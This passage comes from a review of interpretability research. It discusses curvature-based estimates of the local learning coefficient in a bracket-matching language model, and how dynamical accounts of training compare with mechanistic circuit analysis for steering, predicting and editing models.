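The usual method of estimating an LLC, which samples weights near the trained ones, did not work well at this scale. With standard settings, the samples moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. Much tighter limits made the estimate reflect only the distribution the researchers had chosen to sample from. Ji and colleagues therefore sampled only from a region where the predictions stayed nearly the same. They also calculated how much of each estimate came from ordinary curvature, meaning how steeply the loss rises in each direction.

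If the loss around the trained weights is a simple quadratic valley, the estimate for one component is

$$q = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \frac{s_i}{1+s_i}, \qquad s_i = \tau r^2 \mu_i.$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the curvature in direction $i$, $r$ sets how far the samples can spread, and $\tau$ sets how strongly the sampling is weighted towards low loss. For a component with three directions, where $s_i$ is 99, 1 and 0.01, the estimate is $0.495 + 0.25 + 0.005 = 0.75$. When $\tau$ is large, the estimate is about half the number of constrained directions.

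Changes in a component's total curvature between neighbouring checkpoints tracked changes in the effect of removing it, with a median partial rank correlation of 0.51. The result was similar on independent inputs. But most of the agreement came from a trend shared across the whole model, so total curvature is better evidence of when the model is changing than of which component is responsible.

The count of constrained directions was more specific to individual components. It followed changes in causal effect across the components as a group, but not the continued growth of a component already in the circuit. This may be because a head can strengthen its output without more of its weights becoming constrained. For pairs of components, the extra effect of changing both sets of weights together tracked the extra effect of removing both components.

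This is a useful check on a theory that researchers had tested mainly in small models, but it covers only one model and one task. The model is moderately good at the task, with a final accuracy of 59.5%, which somewhat understates its ability because 77% of its errors were opening brackets, and these were usually legal continuations too. Curvature accounts for much of the reported agreement, and researchers were using it to measure the importance of weights long before this study. The results are therefore weaker evidence for the parts of singular learning theory that go beyond curvature.

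The study also didn't change anything about training, so it can't explain why the circuit formed. It shows only that two descriptions of a component tend to change together. If the measures prove reliable elsewhere, researchers could use them to decide where to look for a new mechanism while a model is still training. They would still need interventions to find out what the mechanism does.

### What each kind of account can do

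Dynamical accounts are better suited than mechanistic ones to choosing training data. Wang and Murfet found strings that, when added to the training data, made all 100 retrained networks count, and they did this without identifying a circuit in any of them. A description of the counting circuit would not have told them which strings to add. However, this kind of control is still rare. Biderman and colleagues give the example of an image generator that should draw women in each profession at the rate found in US employment statistics. Matching those proportions in the training images is not enough, and no current training method produces this result.

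Dynamical accounts are also better for predicting other runs, because they concern the process that all the runs share. A circuit found in one finished network is little help in predicting what another seed will learn, unless researchers have checked that the circuit recurs. Partly trained models can help too. In a study that Biderman and colleagues cite, intermediate checkpoints were better than smaller, fully trained models at predicting what a language model would finally memorise.

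Researchers have to look inside a finished model to locate a fault in it. They might suspect from the history of CLIP's training that it relies on written words, but they could identify the neurons involved only by examining the model. Similarly, knowing that weight decay favours counting in three-layer networks doesn't show which part of a particular network accepts `))((`.

Editing a finished model without further training also requires knowledge of its parts. Making attention uniform pushed some bracket networks towards nesting and others away from it, so a researcher would have to know which heads a network had before choosing that edit. Fine-tuning doesn't require this knowledge, but its effects can spread far beyond the training examples, as emergent misalignment shows. Direct edits carry a similar risk. In Li and colleagues' networks, disabling attention had effects on familiar strings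 that correlated only weakly (0.24) with its effects on the excluded ones, so an edit that looks harmless in ordinary tests may still change how a network handles unfamiliar inputs.
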